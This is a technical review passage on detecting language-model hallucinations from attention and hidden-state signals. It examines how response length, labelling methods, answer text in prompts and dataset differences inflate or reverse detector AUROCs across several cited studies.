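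SAUQ always treats a steep spectrum as a reason for doubt. It can be compared directly with these results because its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of M. Going by σ alone, this rule is right for MedHallu and wrong for HaluEval. The comparison is only suggestive, because SAUQ uses the whole spectrum of a few selected heads in a much larger model.

Response length may partly explain the reversal. Hallucinated answers tend to be longer than factual ones in HaluEval and shorter in MedHallu, and the example of local attention shows that a longer text can have lower conductance for purely arithmetic reasons. Length alone would therefore produce differences in the directions observed. Dahlem and colleagues control for length in their AUROC values, and conductance features on HaluEval still reach 0.62 to 0.82 for Pythia-160M. But they report whichever direction gives the higher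 AUROC, so these values show that a signal remains without showing its direction. When they compared answers of similar length, the direction was consistent in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Much of the signal in conductance comes from how much attention each token receives. Dahlem and colleagues compared real attention maps with randomised ones that kept those totals. Relative to the randomised maps, conductance was close to chance, at 0.51 to 0.57, while σ still reached 0.72 to 0.80. The conductance result fits the finding that sink scores, which are averages of attention received, can replace Laplacian eigenvalues. The σ result suggests that the way tokens share their attention adds information that sink scores don't capture.

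### The orientation-blindness theorem

Dahlem and colleagues also prove a limit on what spectral scores can detect. Transposing an attention map reverses every link, so if token 5 attended to token 2, token 2 now attends to token 5. Any score based only on the singular values of M, or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ) / 2, is the same for M and its transpose.

The second statement follows at once, because transposing M leaves its symmetric part unchanged. For singular values, arrange M and its transpose in a larger matrix:

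H = [0, M; Mᵀ, 0]

The nonzero eigenvalues of H are the nonzero singular values of M, each with a plus and a minus sign. Swapping the two blocks of rows and the two blocks of columns turns H into the corresponding matrix for Mᵀ. The swap only relabels the entries, so the eigenvalues stay the same, and M and Mᵀ have the same singular values.

The theorem rules out using such a score to tell whether information flows forwards or backwards. This could matter in models such as BERT, where tokens attend in both directions. In a model with a causal mask, the direction is already known, since every token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The symmetric part also loses no information in this case, because each weight below the diagonal is twice the corresponding entry of the symmetric part, so anyone who knows the mask can recover the whole map. The eigenvalues of the symmetric part do lose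 information, as the eigenvalues of almost any matrix would.

The theorem also doesn't limit a detector's AUROC. A score that can't distinguish a map from its transpose could still separate hallucinated answers from correct ones perfectly if their maps differed in some other way. The theorem doesn't apply to hidden-state methods, whose matrices of dot products are already symmetric.

Its application to existing attention detectors is only partly convincing. The attention score of Sriramanan and colleagues is blind in this sense because it uses the diagonal, which transposition doesn't change. Dahlem and colleagues also count LapEigvals as blind because they say it uses a symmetrised graph, but the original method uses the attention each token receives, which transposition would change.

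To measure what symmetric scores leave out, Dahlem and colleagues compute how much of M is asymmetric. This number is also the same for M and its transpose, so it measures the amount of asymmetry but not its direction. The signal was weak in most tests, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.63, except for Pythia-160M (0.82) and the Flan-T5 decoder (0.78) on HaluEval. Adding it to the conductance features raised the AUROC by an average of 0.012.

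### Larger models and TruthfulQA

Most of these experiments used small or old models, but the HaluEval signal also appears in newer ones. Across three Qwen2.5 models, SmolLM2-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the features based on conductance and σ had length-controlled AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.79, with no sign of a collapse in the Llama model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on these features reached 0.721 on HaluEval but only 0.609 on TruthfulQA and 0.547 on MedHallu.

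On TruthfulQA, the conductance features of the four smaller models scored only 0.53 to 0.61. Each result uses the better of two directions, so none can fall below 0.5 and even noise would score slightly above it. Dahlem and colleagues suggest that these errors come from gaps in knowledge, which may not show up in how attention moves information. But the answers have a median length of only 10 tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that the low scores may instead reflect the difficulty of measuring a spectrum on such short texts.

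Van Dijk's AUROCs of about 0.9 on TruthfulQA suggest that attention may contain a usable signal on that benchmark. Differences in method could explain the gap between this result and that of Dahlem and colleagues. Van Dijk used answers that the models generated themselves and a probe that could weight each head separately, while Dahlem and colleagues ran ready-made answers through the models and summarised all heads together. Van Dijk's result also needs confirmation on a larger set, because it rests on 216 samples with hundreds of heads to choose from. Running both methods on the same answers would show whether the signal is missing from the attention maps or lost when scores combine the heads.

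## Ruling out response length and answer text as the cause

A score can separate hallucinated from correct responses without measuring hallucination. On some benchmarks the hallucinated responses are longer, so any score that rises with length will rank them as more suspect. Other benchmarks include the correct answer in the prompt, where a detector can compare it with the response. In both cases, the score can have a high AUROC on the benchmark but not on ordinary output.

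### How length changes dispersion and drift

Dispersion depends on the number of tokens even if nothing else about a response changes. Suppose the hidden states of T tokens are independent draws from a distribution with mean μ, and let s² be the expected squared distance of a draw from μ. Dispersion uses distances from the tokens' own average, c. Writing h(t) − c as [h(t) − μ] − [c − μ] and expanding the square gives

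E‖h(t) − c‖² = s² − 2s²/T + s²/T = s² × (1 − 1/T)

The term 2s²/T arises because each token makes up 1/T of the average. The last term is the expected squared distance between the average and μ.

D2HScore averages plain distances, not squared ones. With thousands of coordinates that vary independently, distances stay close to their typical value, so the average distance is roughly s × √(1 − 1/T). The table shows both quantities as a share of their limit for very long responses:

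| Tokens | Squared distance | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 71% |
| 7 | 86% | 93% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 31 | 97% | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.5% |

Real tokens are not independent. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes s² × (1 − ρ) × (1 − 1/T), so the effect of length stays the same. If neighbouring tokens resemble each other more than distant ones, dispersion keeps growing with length after it would have levelled off for independent tokens, because longer responses contain more distant pairs.

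Length affects drift in the opposite direction. Drift follows the average of the key tokens, and averaging cancels movements that the tokens don't share. Suppose each of k key tokens moves between layers by a common vector g plus an independent, zero-mean random vector with expected squared length v². The expected squared step of their average is ‖g‖² + v²/k. Ding and colleagues keep a fixed share of the tokens, so k grows with the response and drift tends to fall. The effects of length on the two halves of D2HScore therefore partly cancel.

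Length alone could therefore reverse whether high or low dispersion indicates hallucination between a benchmark whose hallucinated answers are longer and one where they are shorter, as with conductance, the bottleneck measure for attention.

### Length alone as a detector

Dahlem and colleagues measured how well response length alone predicts the labels of three benchmarks, using 300 responses from each:

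| Benchmark | Median tokens | Correlation of length with hallucination | AUROC of length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 7 | +0.70 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | 31 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | −0.13 | 0.56 |

On HaluEval, counting tokens works almost as well as the best spectral scores. Before any control for length, conductance reached 0.97 with Pythia-160M, and the second singular value reached 0.98.

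Response length can affect spectral scores in several ways. Dahlem and colleagues point out that centring the hidden states adds a term of about log(n − 1) to an average log-eigenvalue like the hidden score in *LLM-Check*. *EigenTrack* compares its eigenvalues with a noise law that depends on the ratio of coordinates to tokens, but its window is fixed, so this is a problem only for responses shorter than the window. Length affects average token entropy less, because adding tokens makes the average more stable without pushing it up or down. The highest token entropy in a response tends to rise with length, because a longer response has more chances to contain an extreme value.

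Dividing an eigenvalue by a power of the length may not remove its correlation with length. In GPT-2, one eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.78 with length, and dividing it by the square root of the length changed the correlation to −0.61.

### Length-controlled AUROC

Dahlem and colleagues instead compare responses of similar length. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the responses by length, excluding the prompt, and divide them into bins of equal size. Use the smallest number of bins for which every bin has at least 25 pairs of a hallucinated and a correct response, and the rank correlation between score and length within each bin is below 0.10 in magnitude.
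2. Within each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, and subtract the prediction from each score.
3. Compute the AUROC of the remaining scores in each bin.
4. Average the bins' AUROCs, weighting each by its number of hallucinated–correct pairs.

Here is an invented example with three bins of 100 responses:

| Bin | Hallucinated | Correct | Pairs | AUROC in bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
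| Short | 10 | 90 | 900 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.70 |
| Long | 90 | 10 | 900 | 0.65 |

The length-controlled AUROC is (900 × 0.60 + 2,500 × 0.70 + 900 × 0.65) / 4,300 ≈ 0.67. An ordinary AUROC uses all 22,500 pairs, including 18,200 that combine responses from different bins. If the score always ranks the longer response in those pairs as more suspect, it ranks 17,100 of them correctly. With the same performance within bins, its ordinary AUROC is 0.89.

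In the real data, the control lowered AUROC by up to 0.28. The reduction was 0.13 for conductance on HaluEval with Pythia-160M and about 0.09 for hidden-state features, while the AUROC of output entropy barely changed. The control is designed to reduce the AUROC of length alone to about 0.50.

Some signal remained in the older detectors. The hidden-state features from *LLM-Check* had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.72 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its attention features between 0.52 and 0.77. A linear version of *EigenTrack* scored between 0.50 and 0.63. As with the conductance results, these figures are for whichever polarity gives the higher value. Many are imprecise, such as the 0.71 for hidden-state features with GPT-2 on HaluEval, which has a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.81.

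The control works poorly where hallucinated and correct responses hardly overlap in length. In HaluEval, a few percent of the shortest quarter of responses are hallucinated, compared with about 99% of the longest quarter. Most of the usable comparisons therefore come from the middle of the length range. The rule of 25 pairs also allows very small samples, since five hallucinated and five correct responses are enough to form 25 pairs.

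Controlling for length can also remove part of a real effect. A model that makes an early mistake may add false claims to support it, which makes the response longer. Length is then a consequence of the hallucination, and a deployed detector could reasonably use it. But researchers still need to control for length to show that hallucination changes the geometry of hidden states or attention.

### Labels that depend on length

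The examples so far assume correct labels, but many studies assign labels with a formula that itself depends on length, commonly ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, though not necessarily side by side. It then combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers into an F1 score. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The shared sequence covers 1/6 of the answer and all of the reference, so F1 is 2 × (1/6) / (1/6 + 1) ≈ 0.29. With the common threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination.

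Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish two effects of labelling errors. Errors unrelated to a detector's score add noise and tend to move its AUROC towards 0.5. If the errors and the score both depend on response length, they shift the AUROC systematically and can change which detector appears best.

Suppose a detector uses only length to score 100 answers, of which 25 are short and correct, 25 long and correct, 25 short and wrong, and 25 long and wrong. Length is unrelated to truth in this set, so the detector's true AUROC is 0.5. If the labelling rule rejects 15 of the long correct answers, 40 of the 65 answers labelled as hallucinated are long, compared with 10 of the 35 labelled as correct. The measured AUROC rises to 0.66, although the detector still cannot distinguish wrong answers from correct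 ones.

Santilli and colleagues tested seven ways of labelling answers with eight uncertainty scores, four models and four datasets. They also had four people check each of 450 answers. The labelling methods that agreed best with people used a language model to compare the answer with the reference. Token and character counts were competitive with the uncertainty scores under labels based on word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when language models assigned the labels.

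Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, ran a similar check on scores that use hidden states. Their annotators judged only 40% of the answers that ROUGE flagged as hallucinated to be wrong or refusals. The 200 annotated answers deliberately included cases where ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary data may be lower. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, replacing the ROUGE labels with the judge's labels reduced the AUROC of EigenScore, which measures the spread between sampled answers, from 0.873 to 0.669. The AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this second drop as 45.9%, but it is 31% of the original value.

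Better labels did not eliminate the effect of length in this study. The table gives average AUROC over three question-answering datasets with labels from the language-model judge:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank of the hidden states | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of a single answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
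| Disagreement in meaning between ten answers | 0.773 | 0.732 |

The length of a single answer is about as good at detecting hallucinations as effective rank, a measure of how many directions a spectrum occupies. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so much of its performance may come from length. The study did not compute length-controlled AUROCs, which would show how well EigenScore performs without the effect of length.

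The two studies differ on how well length still predicts hallucination when a language model assigns the labels, possibly because Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations, and refusals may have a characteristic length. The studies also use different models and prompts. Researchers therefore need to measure the length baseline on their own responses rather than take it from another study.

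### Length in the D2HScore experiments

Ding and colleagues label responses by exact match, which avoids ROUGE's bias against long answers. But their main comparison has no length baseline and doesn't compare responses of similar length, so it cannot rule out length as a cause.

The factor √(1 − 1/T) is too small to explain the results on step-by-step answers. Going from 100 to 300 tokens raises it by only about 0.3%. The factor matters more if a model skips the reasoning and writes only a line such as "Answer: B". Such responses have low dispersion because they contain few tokens, and they may be wrong more often because the model did no reasoning.

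Length can also affect the score indirectly. Long responses may contain different proportions of numbers, line breaks and repeated phrases, and the longest may stop at the token limit before giving an answer. Saghir's adaptation of the score to input texts could barely detect spam among messages of similar length, which shows how serious such effects can be. A simple first test would be to compute the AUROC of length alone on the original responses.

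### Answer text in the prompt

In *PARALLAX* (May 2026), Hussain and Kantarcioglu examine a shortcut that controlling for length does not remove. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. In their setup, the prompt includes the candidate answers for HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and Legal (questions about court cases), but not for RAGTruth or HaluBench (questions from several fields). They ran every method on Llama-3.3-70B, and a smaller selection on 11 other models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using only TruthfulQA and HaluBench for those models.

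To test how well hallucinations can be detected from wording alone, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built TxtEmb, a baseline that uses no internal signals. It turns each text into a vector of word counts, giving rare words more weight, and measures the cosine similarity between two of these vectors. TxtEmb reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, so a score of 0.95 there doesn't show that a detector uses anything beyond wording.

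The published formula for TxtEmb cannot have produced the paper's reported AUROC of 0.69. It compares the hallucinated answer with the correct one, which gives a single score per question. Each of the 817 TruthfulQA questions has one correct and one hallucinated answer, so both answers would get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5. The program may instead have compared each response with the correct answer. That comparison is still relevant when the prompt contains the correct answer, but it would not show that hallucinated answers are recognisable by their wording alone.

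A similar AUROC doesn't prove that two methods use the same information. They could make different mistakes and still rank about the same number of pairs correctly. Re-running a detector without the answer text gives more direct evidence, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu did this for their probe.

### Results on the six datasets

That probe, DRIFT, is trained on labels, unlike the training-free drift score in D2HScore. It averages the hidden states of the response tokens at each of the study's four chosen layers, which lie between 60 and 85% of the model's depth. For each of the six pairs of layers, it takes the vector difference between the two averages, the length of that vector and the cosine similarity of the averages. In Llama-3.3-70B this gives 6 × (8,192 + 2) = 49,164 numbers, which go into a logistic regression.

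These are the AUROC values of selected methods on Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxtEmb, text only | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA, single-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
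| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HalluShift, simplified | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Average log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

When the researchers repeated the HaluEval test with responses that the model generated freely, DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They attribute most of the original score to the answer text. But the new test also replaced the responses, and a model's own errors may be harder to detect than false answers written for a benchmark, so the drop of 0.34 reflects at least two changes. Removing the candidate answers from the prompt while keeping the original responses would separate their effects.

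The trained probes did much better on HaluBench. Across all 12 models, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.879 and never fell below 0.77. This is the strongest evidence in the study for a signal inside the model. But TxtEmb also reached 0.77, so the wording of the answers may account for part of the result.

HalluShift's 0.31 on HaluBench would be about three standard errors below chance (0.5) even with a test set of only 100 responses. This version measures the change in direction between two layers, so if high values are taken as a sign of hallucination, hallucinated responses changed direction less than correct ones. D2HScore also associates low change with hallucination. If low values were taken as the sign instead, this simple measure would score 0.69.

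Response length could explain that result too. Four different methods all scored 0.67 on HaluBench, and three probes trained on other datasets scored between 0.31 and 0.35, about as far below 0.5 as the four methods were above it. A single property that differs between the two classes, such as length, could produce this pattern if some scores rise with it and others fall. Hussain and Kantarcioglu include no length baseline, so this remains a conjecture.

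### Whether the change between layers matters

DRIFT's good result on HaluBench could come from the change between layers or simply from the content of the layers. To find out, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a second probe, DRIFT-concat, that receives the averaged hidden states of the layers side by side, without differences, cosines or lengths. Averaged over the 12 models, it did slightly better:

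| Probe | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT-concat | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| SAPLMA | 0.706 | 0.879 |

Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, so it can build any difference between two layers by giving them opposite weights. The only new information in DRIFT is therefore the six cosines and six lengths, which measure how much the representation changed, and they evidently did not improve the average result. The comparison is not quite exact, because the description of DRIFT-concat lists only the layers at 60, 70 and 80%.

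A test of single layers supports the same conclusion. On HaluBench, a probe on the layer at 85% of the model's depth reached 0.898, compared with 0.915 for all four layers, even though a single layer contains no measurement of change between layers. Performance rose steadily with depth, from 0.741 at 20%. On TruthfulQA, the best single layer, at 80% depth, reached 0.718, compared with 0.729 for all four.

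These results weaken the claim that hallucination is mainly visible in the amount of change between layers. A drift score could still be useful to people without labels. A trained probe can find the relevant pattern in the hidden states directly, whereas a fixed formula such as a drift score has to summarise them.

### Near-chance results on RAGTruth

The probes that reached an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench scored only 0.46 and 0.47 on RAGTruth. One label-free method, which trains on deliberately corrupted responses, scored 0.57. With 153 responses in one class and 347 in the other, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03, or 0.06 if the figures use only the held-out fifth, so 0.57 could be a weak signal or noise. The paper states in one passage that no method significantly exceeds chance on RAGTruth, but in another it describes this method as the only label-free one that does.

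The paper also states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table contains two exceptions. PRISM, a trained probe, scored 0.39, and activation variance, a logistic regression on how much hidden states differ between ten sampled responses, scored 0.78. If 0.78 is correct, RAGTruth is not the unsolved benchmark that Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe. The paper never discusses this score, but it appears again in a second table in the appendix, so it may not be a typing error.

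The same method's 0.27 on TruthfulQA is also odd. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute it to models repeating popular myths confidently, which makes the variance low when the answer is false. This would account for a reversed training-free score, but a probe should learn the correct direction from its labelled examples. The data split could be responsible, because they balanced it by label and do not mention keeping the two answers to a question together. If both answers have nearly the same variance, a probe that memorises the "hallucinated" label for one in the training set will wrongly give the same label to the correct answer in the test set.

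### Transfer between datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on all six. Rows show the training data and columns the test data:

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| MedHallu | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
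| Legal | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| RAGTruth | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| HaluBench | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

Most transfers are close to chance. The best, from HaluEval to HaluBench, reaches 0.73. Hussain and Kantarcioglu cite it as evidence that probes transfer well between datasets of the same format, but they classify these two datasets as having different formats.

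The scores in this table also differ from the main results even where the training and test data come from the same dataset. DRIFT scores 0.64 on HaluEval in this table, 0.96 in the main table and 0.91 in a table of confidence intervals. On HaluBench it scores 0.80 in this table and 0.91 in the main table. The paper doesn't explain the differences, so the transfer results are better evidence for a general weakness than for any particular score.

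### Limits of the comparison

*PARALLAX* leaves out D2HScore, attention eigenvalues and all other attention-spectrum scores, so it doesn't show how they would perform under the same conditions.

Some of the baselines are also simplified, including HalluShift, which lacks its trained network here. INSIDE measures the spread of a set of sampled answers, so it cannot distinguish a correct answer from a hallucinated one to the same question. That alone would put its score near 0.50 on a benchmark with paired answers.

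Another problem may affect every method that needs several samples. According to the appendix, the researchers used greedy decoding for all generation, which would produce the same response ten times. The high scores for activation variance suggest that the samples varied, because identical responses would have no variance. But if the greedy setting applied to INSIDE, its score of 0.50 would have nothing to do with hallucination.

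HaluBench may contain more shortcuts than the paper suggests. A diagram shows TxtEmb with an AUROC of about 0.50 on the datasets without answers in the prompt, but the table lists 0.77 for HaluBench. The highest HaluBench score, 0.97, comes from a method that, according to the paper, needs answers in the prompt.

The term "live generation" may also be misleading. HaluBench has exactly 250 hallucinated and 250 correct responses, and the paper lists this single set of labels for all 12 models. If each model had written its own responses, the counts would differ between models. The researchers therefore probably recorded the hidden states by running each model on existing responses (forced scoring). In that case, the 0.91 applies to errors in existing text, not to a model's own hallucinations.

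## Setting the direction and threshold on a new model or dataset

To use a detector, one must decide whether high or low scores suggest hallucination, which layer to read, and how extreme a score must be to trigger a flag. Published results rarely show which choices will work best on a new model or dataset. Yeats and colleagues found that even within one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the best choices differ between subjects.

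### Three subjects in one model

Their dataset has 550 questions with numeric answers: 400 multiplications of two numbers between 40 and 59, 70 questions about the year of a historical event, and 80 about how often a word appears in a sequence. They created errors by changing the correct number. The most severe errors are off by 100 to 999 in multiplication, 21 to 50 years in history, and 3 in counting. The table gives the AUROC for these errors, with the best of the 32 layers in brackets. The last column combines similar numbers of questions from each subject.

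| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 (30) | 0.69 (16) | 0.53 (14) | 0.57 (30) |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 (30) | 0.56 (16) | 0.53 (30) | 0.56 (30) |
| Attention score | 0.86 (31) | 0.75 (16) | 0.65 (16) | 0.60 (30) |

The low figures for all three subjects together don't mean that the scores stop working within each subject. In the combined set, only about a third of the pairs that AUROC compares come from the same subject. Suppose the subjects' typical scores lie so far apart that every multiplication response scores above every history response. A detector that flags high scores is then right whenever the multiplication response is the hallucinated one and wrong whenever it is the correct one, so pairs from different subjects average 0.5. For the hidden score, this gives

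1/3 × (0.92 + 0.69 + 0.53) / 3 + 2/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57,

which is the measured value. The same calculation gives 0.56 for matrix entropy and 0.58 for the attention score, close to the measured 0.56 and 0.60. Differences between subjects can therefore account for almost the entire drop. A separate threshold for each subject would help with multiplication and history, but not with counting, where the hidden score barely works at all.

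Combining groups can also make a detector look better than it is. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained a probe to judge answers that six other models had written from supplied texts. Its AUROC was 0.894 over all answers but averaged 0.857 when they calculated it separately for each model. The six models' hallucination rates ranged from 9% to 56%, so a probe raises its overall AUROC simply by giving higher scores to the less reliable models' answers.

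The direction also depends on the type of error. The attention score, like the hidden score, reverses on answers that repeat themselves with conflicting numbers, where its AUROC is 0.08 across the three subjects. A rule that flags high values catches some wrong numbers but misses these incoherent answers, and a rule that flags low values does the opposite. This reversal happens within one dataset, whereas conductance reverses between HaluEval and MedHallu.

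The published AUROCs for the test of verbal confidence come from its highest level, where the inserted word is "not", as in "is not 2438". That word makes the answer false, so the hidden score's AUROC of 0.69 there doesn't measure how the score responds to hedges such as "probably".

### Comparing an answer with altered versions

To remove the differences between subjects, Yeats and colleagues compare each response with altered copies of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the stated answer, run all six copies through the model, and compute

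normalised score = (score of the response − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the six copies' scores. A correct response should score lower than its altered copies, while a wrong one should not stand out in this way.

Suppose a correct response has a hidden score of 4.8 and its copies score 5.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.2. The copies have a mean of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the response's normalised score is −3.7. If a change of subject raised all seven scores by 2, the normalised score would still be −3.7.

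On the smallest errors in the combined set, this normalisation raised the AUROC of the hidden score and matrix entropy by 40 points, to 0.96, and that of the attention score by 34 points, to 0.89. Aligning the three subjects can explain only part of this gain, because the hidden score averaged 0.68 within subjects on these errors (0.88 in multiplication, 0.66 in history and 0.51 in counting). The rest must come from removing differences between questions within a subject, such as question length or the size of the numbers.

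The test favours the method when a wrong answer is off by exactly 1, 2 or 5, because one of the altered copies then contains the correct answer. That copy's low score pulls down the mean and makes the wrong answer look worse. Every small error in counting is off by one of these amounts, as are about three in five in history and one in three in multiplication. For other errors, the method compares one wrong number with six others. It can still work, because correct answers should stand out from their neighbours.

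Yeats and colleagues don't compare their method with the simpler baseline of checking whether the model gives the stated number a higher probability than the neighbouring numbers. Comparing the two would show whether the geometry of the hidden states adds anything to the probabilities.

The method is hard to apply to ordinary text. A program must first find the words that make up the answer, which Yeats and colleagues suggest leaving to another language model. It must then supply false alternatives that are equally plausible. This is easy with most numbers, but subtracting 5 from a count of 3 gives −2, which is not a plausible count. Replacing "Paris" with another city may change the number of tokens and therefore the score. Some questions have several correct answers, so an altered copy may be true. A summary can contain dozens of claims, and each would need its own set of copies. With six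 copies per claim, the detector needs seven forward passes where the original score needs one.

### A separate direction for each dataset

Trained probes avoid the choice of polarity by learning it from labels, but what they learn may apply only to the training data. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, examined this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used forced scoring on correct and hallucinated responses from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, and kept the hidden state of each sequence's last token. They then computed

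δ = average hidden state of hallucinated responses − average hidden state of correct responses

and tested how much of the signal lies along this one direction. These are the average AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| δ and four further directions | 0.891 |
| All coordinates, without regularisation | 0.928 |
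| All coordinates, with regularisation | 0.952 |
| All coordinates after removing δ | 0.499 |

Regularisation penalises large weights, which keeps a probe with about 4,000 inputs from fitting noise. Position along δ accounts for 74% of the regularised probe's advantage over chance, although less than 3% of the hidden states' total variance lies along δ.

This direction changes from one dataset to another. The cosine between the δ of two datasets averaged only 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. Random directions in a space of this size would average about 0.013, so the datasets share a small component. But the paper reports absolute values, so that component could have opposite signs in different datasets.

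On average, the two classes lie 1.52 standard deviations apart along δ. If the hidden states varied equally in every direction, a probe that used the δ of another dataset, at a cosine of 0.12, would separate the classes by 0.12 × 1.52 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations, for an AUROC of about 0.55. At a cosine of 0.85, the AUROC would be about 0.82. Real hidden states don't vary equally in every direction, so these values are only rough estimates of how well a probe would transfer.

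Lee and colleagues argue that the directions differ because the datasets contain different types of hallucination, not because they are formatted differently. The comparison with the two halves of TruthfulQA can't establish this, because both halves share a format and answer style as well as a type of error. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same type of error in two formats.

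With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on ready-made answers. In a small pilot, they applied the same δ to 817 answers that the model itself had generated for the same benchmark, and the AUROC fell to 0.477, which is indistinguishable from chance. A detector for a model's own output therefore needs calibration on that output.

Some labelled data from the new dataset helps. Lee and colleagues adapted a Mistral-7B probe with 500 such examples and obtained an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on that dataset. They describe this as a rapid recovery, but they report no probe trained on the 500 examples alone, so it isn't clear whether the original training data helped.

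### Why a linear probe fails without the mean difference

Lee and colleagues take the fall to 0.499 as confirmation that δ is necessary for detection. For a linear probe, this result follows from the mathematics and would occur with any dataset. Removing δ gives both classes the same average hidden state. Logistic regression then minimizes its training loss by setting every weight to zero, because the gradient at that point is proportional to the difference between the class averages, which is now zero. It gives all responses the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

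The classes could still differ in their spread. For example, correct responses might have the values −1 and 1 on a single coordinate, and hallucinated ones −3 and 3. Both classes average 0, and ranking responses by the coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.5, but ranking them by its square gives an AUROC of 1. The probe's collapse is therefore not evidence that spread is uninformative about hallucination.

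In the same study, a small neural network, which could in principle use differences in variance, also averaged 0.952 on the full hidden states. This suggests that such differences add little once the class averages are available, but Lee and colleagues didn't train the network on states with δ removed. The eigenvalues of the two classes' covariance matrices were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.96 to 0.98 on TruthfulQA, but correlation ignores scale and would be just as high if every eigenvalue of one class were twice as large.

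Neither result applies to dispersion as Ding and colleagues measure it. Lee and colleagues keep one vector per response, which doesn't record how the tokens within that response differ. Their study includes the scores from *LLM-Check* as a baseline, but reports an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for them on all three datasets. A working score would be very unlikely to match chance to three decimals on all three, so the implementation probably gave every response the same value.

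### Probes that transfer between datasets

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer. Its method is different from Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe of the same name, and it doesn't measure drift. It passes the hidden states of a single middle layer to a small neural network with 3 to 37 million parameters, which learns to predict whether the model's answer is correct. One version uses only the question's tokens, so it can run before the model writes anything. The other also uses the answer's tokens.

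In the transfer test, the detector was trained on one of four question-answering datasets and applied to the others, using layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B throughout. Most AUROCs fell between 0.72 and 0.88 with the question alone and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer included. In *PARALLAX*, by contrast, most transfers between datasets performed near chance.

The type of question probably explains much of the difference. All four datasets, TriviaQA, NQ-Open, WebQuestions and MMLU-Pro, ask for facts that the model must recall without a supporting text. A detector can do well on all of them by recognising whether the model knows the subject. The version that uses only the question shows this, since it runs before there is an answer that could contain errors. Bhatnagar and colleagues say that their method detects missing knowledge but not reasoning errors or false beliefs learned in training. The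 earlier LapEigvals result fits this explanation, because that probe transferred well from TriviaQA to NQ-Open but poorly to TruthfulQA, which consists of common misconceptions.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also labelled answers that the model had generated itself, whereas Lee and colleagues used ready-made answers. Bhatnagar and colleagues had about 31,000 answers for TriviaQA and 24,000 for NQ-Open, far more than the roughly 400 training examples that Hussain and Kantarcioglu had for most datasets. The choice of layer may have helped slightly, because layer 19 is next to the layer that worked best on WebQuestions, one of the target datasets.

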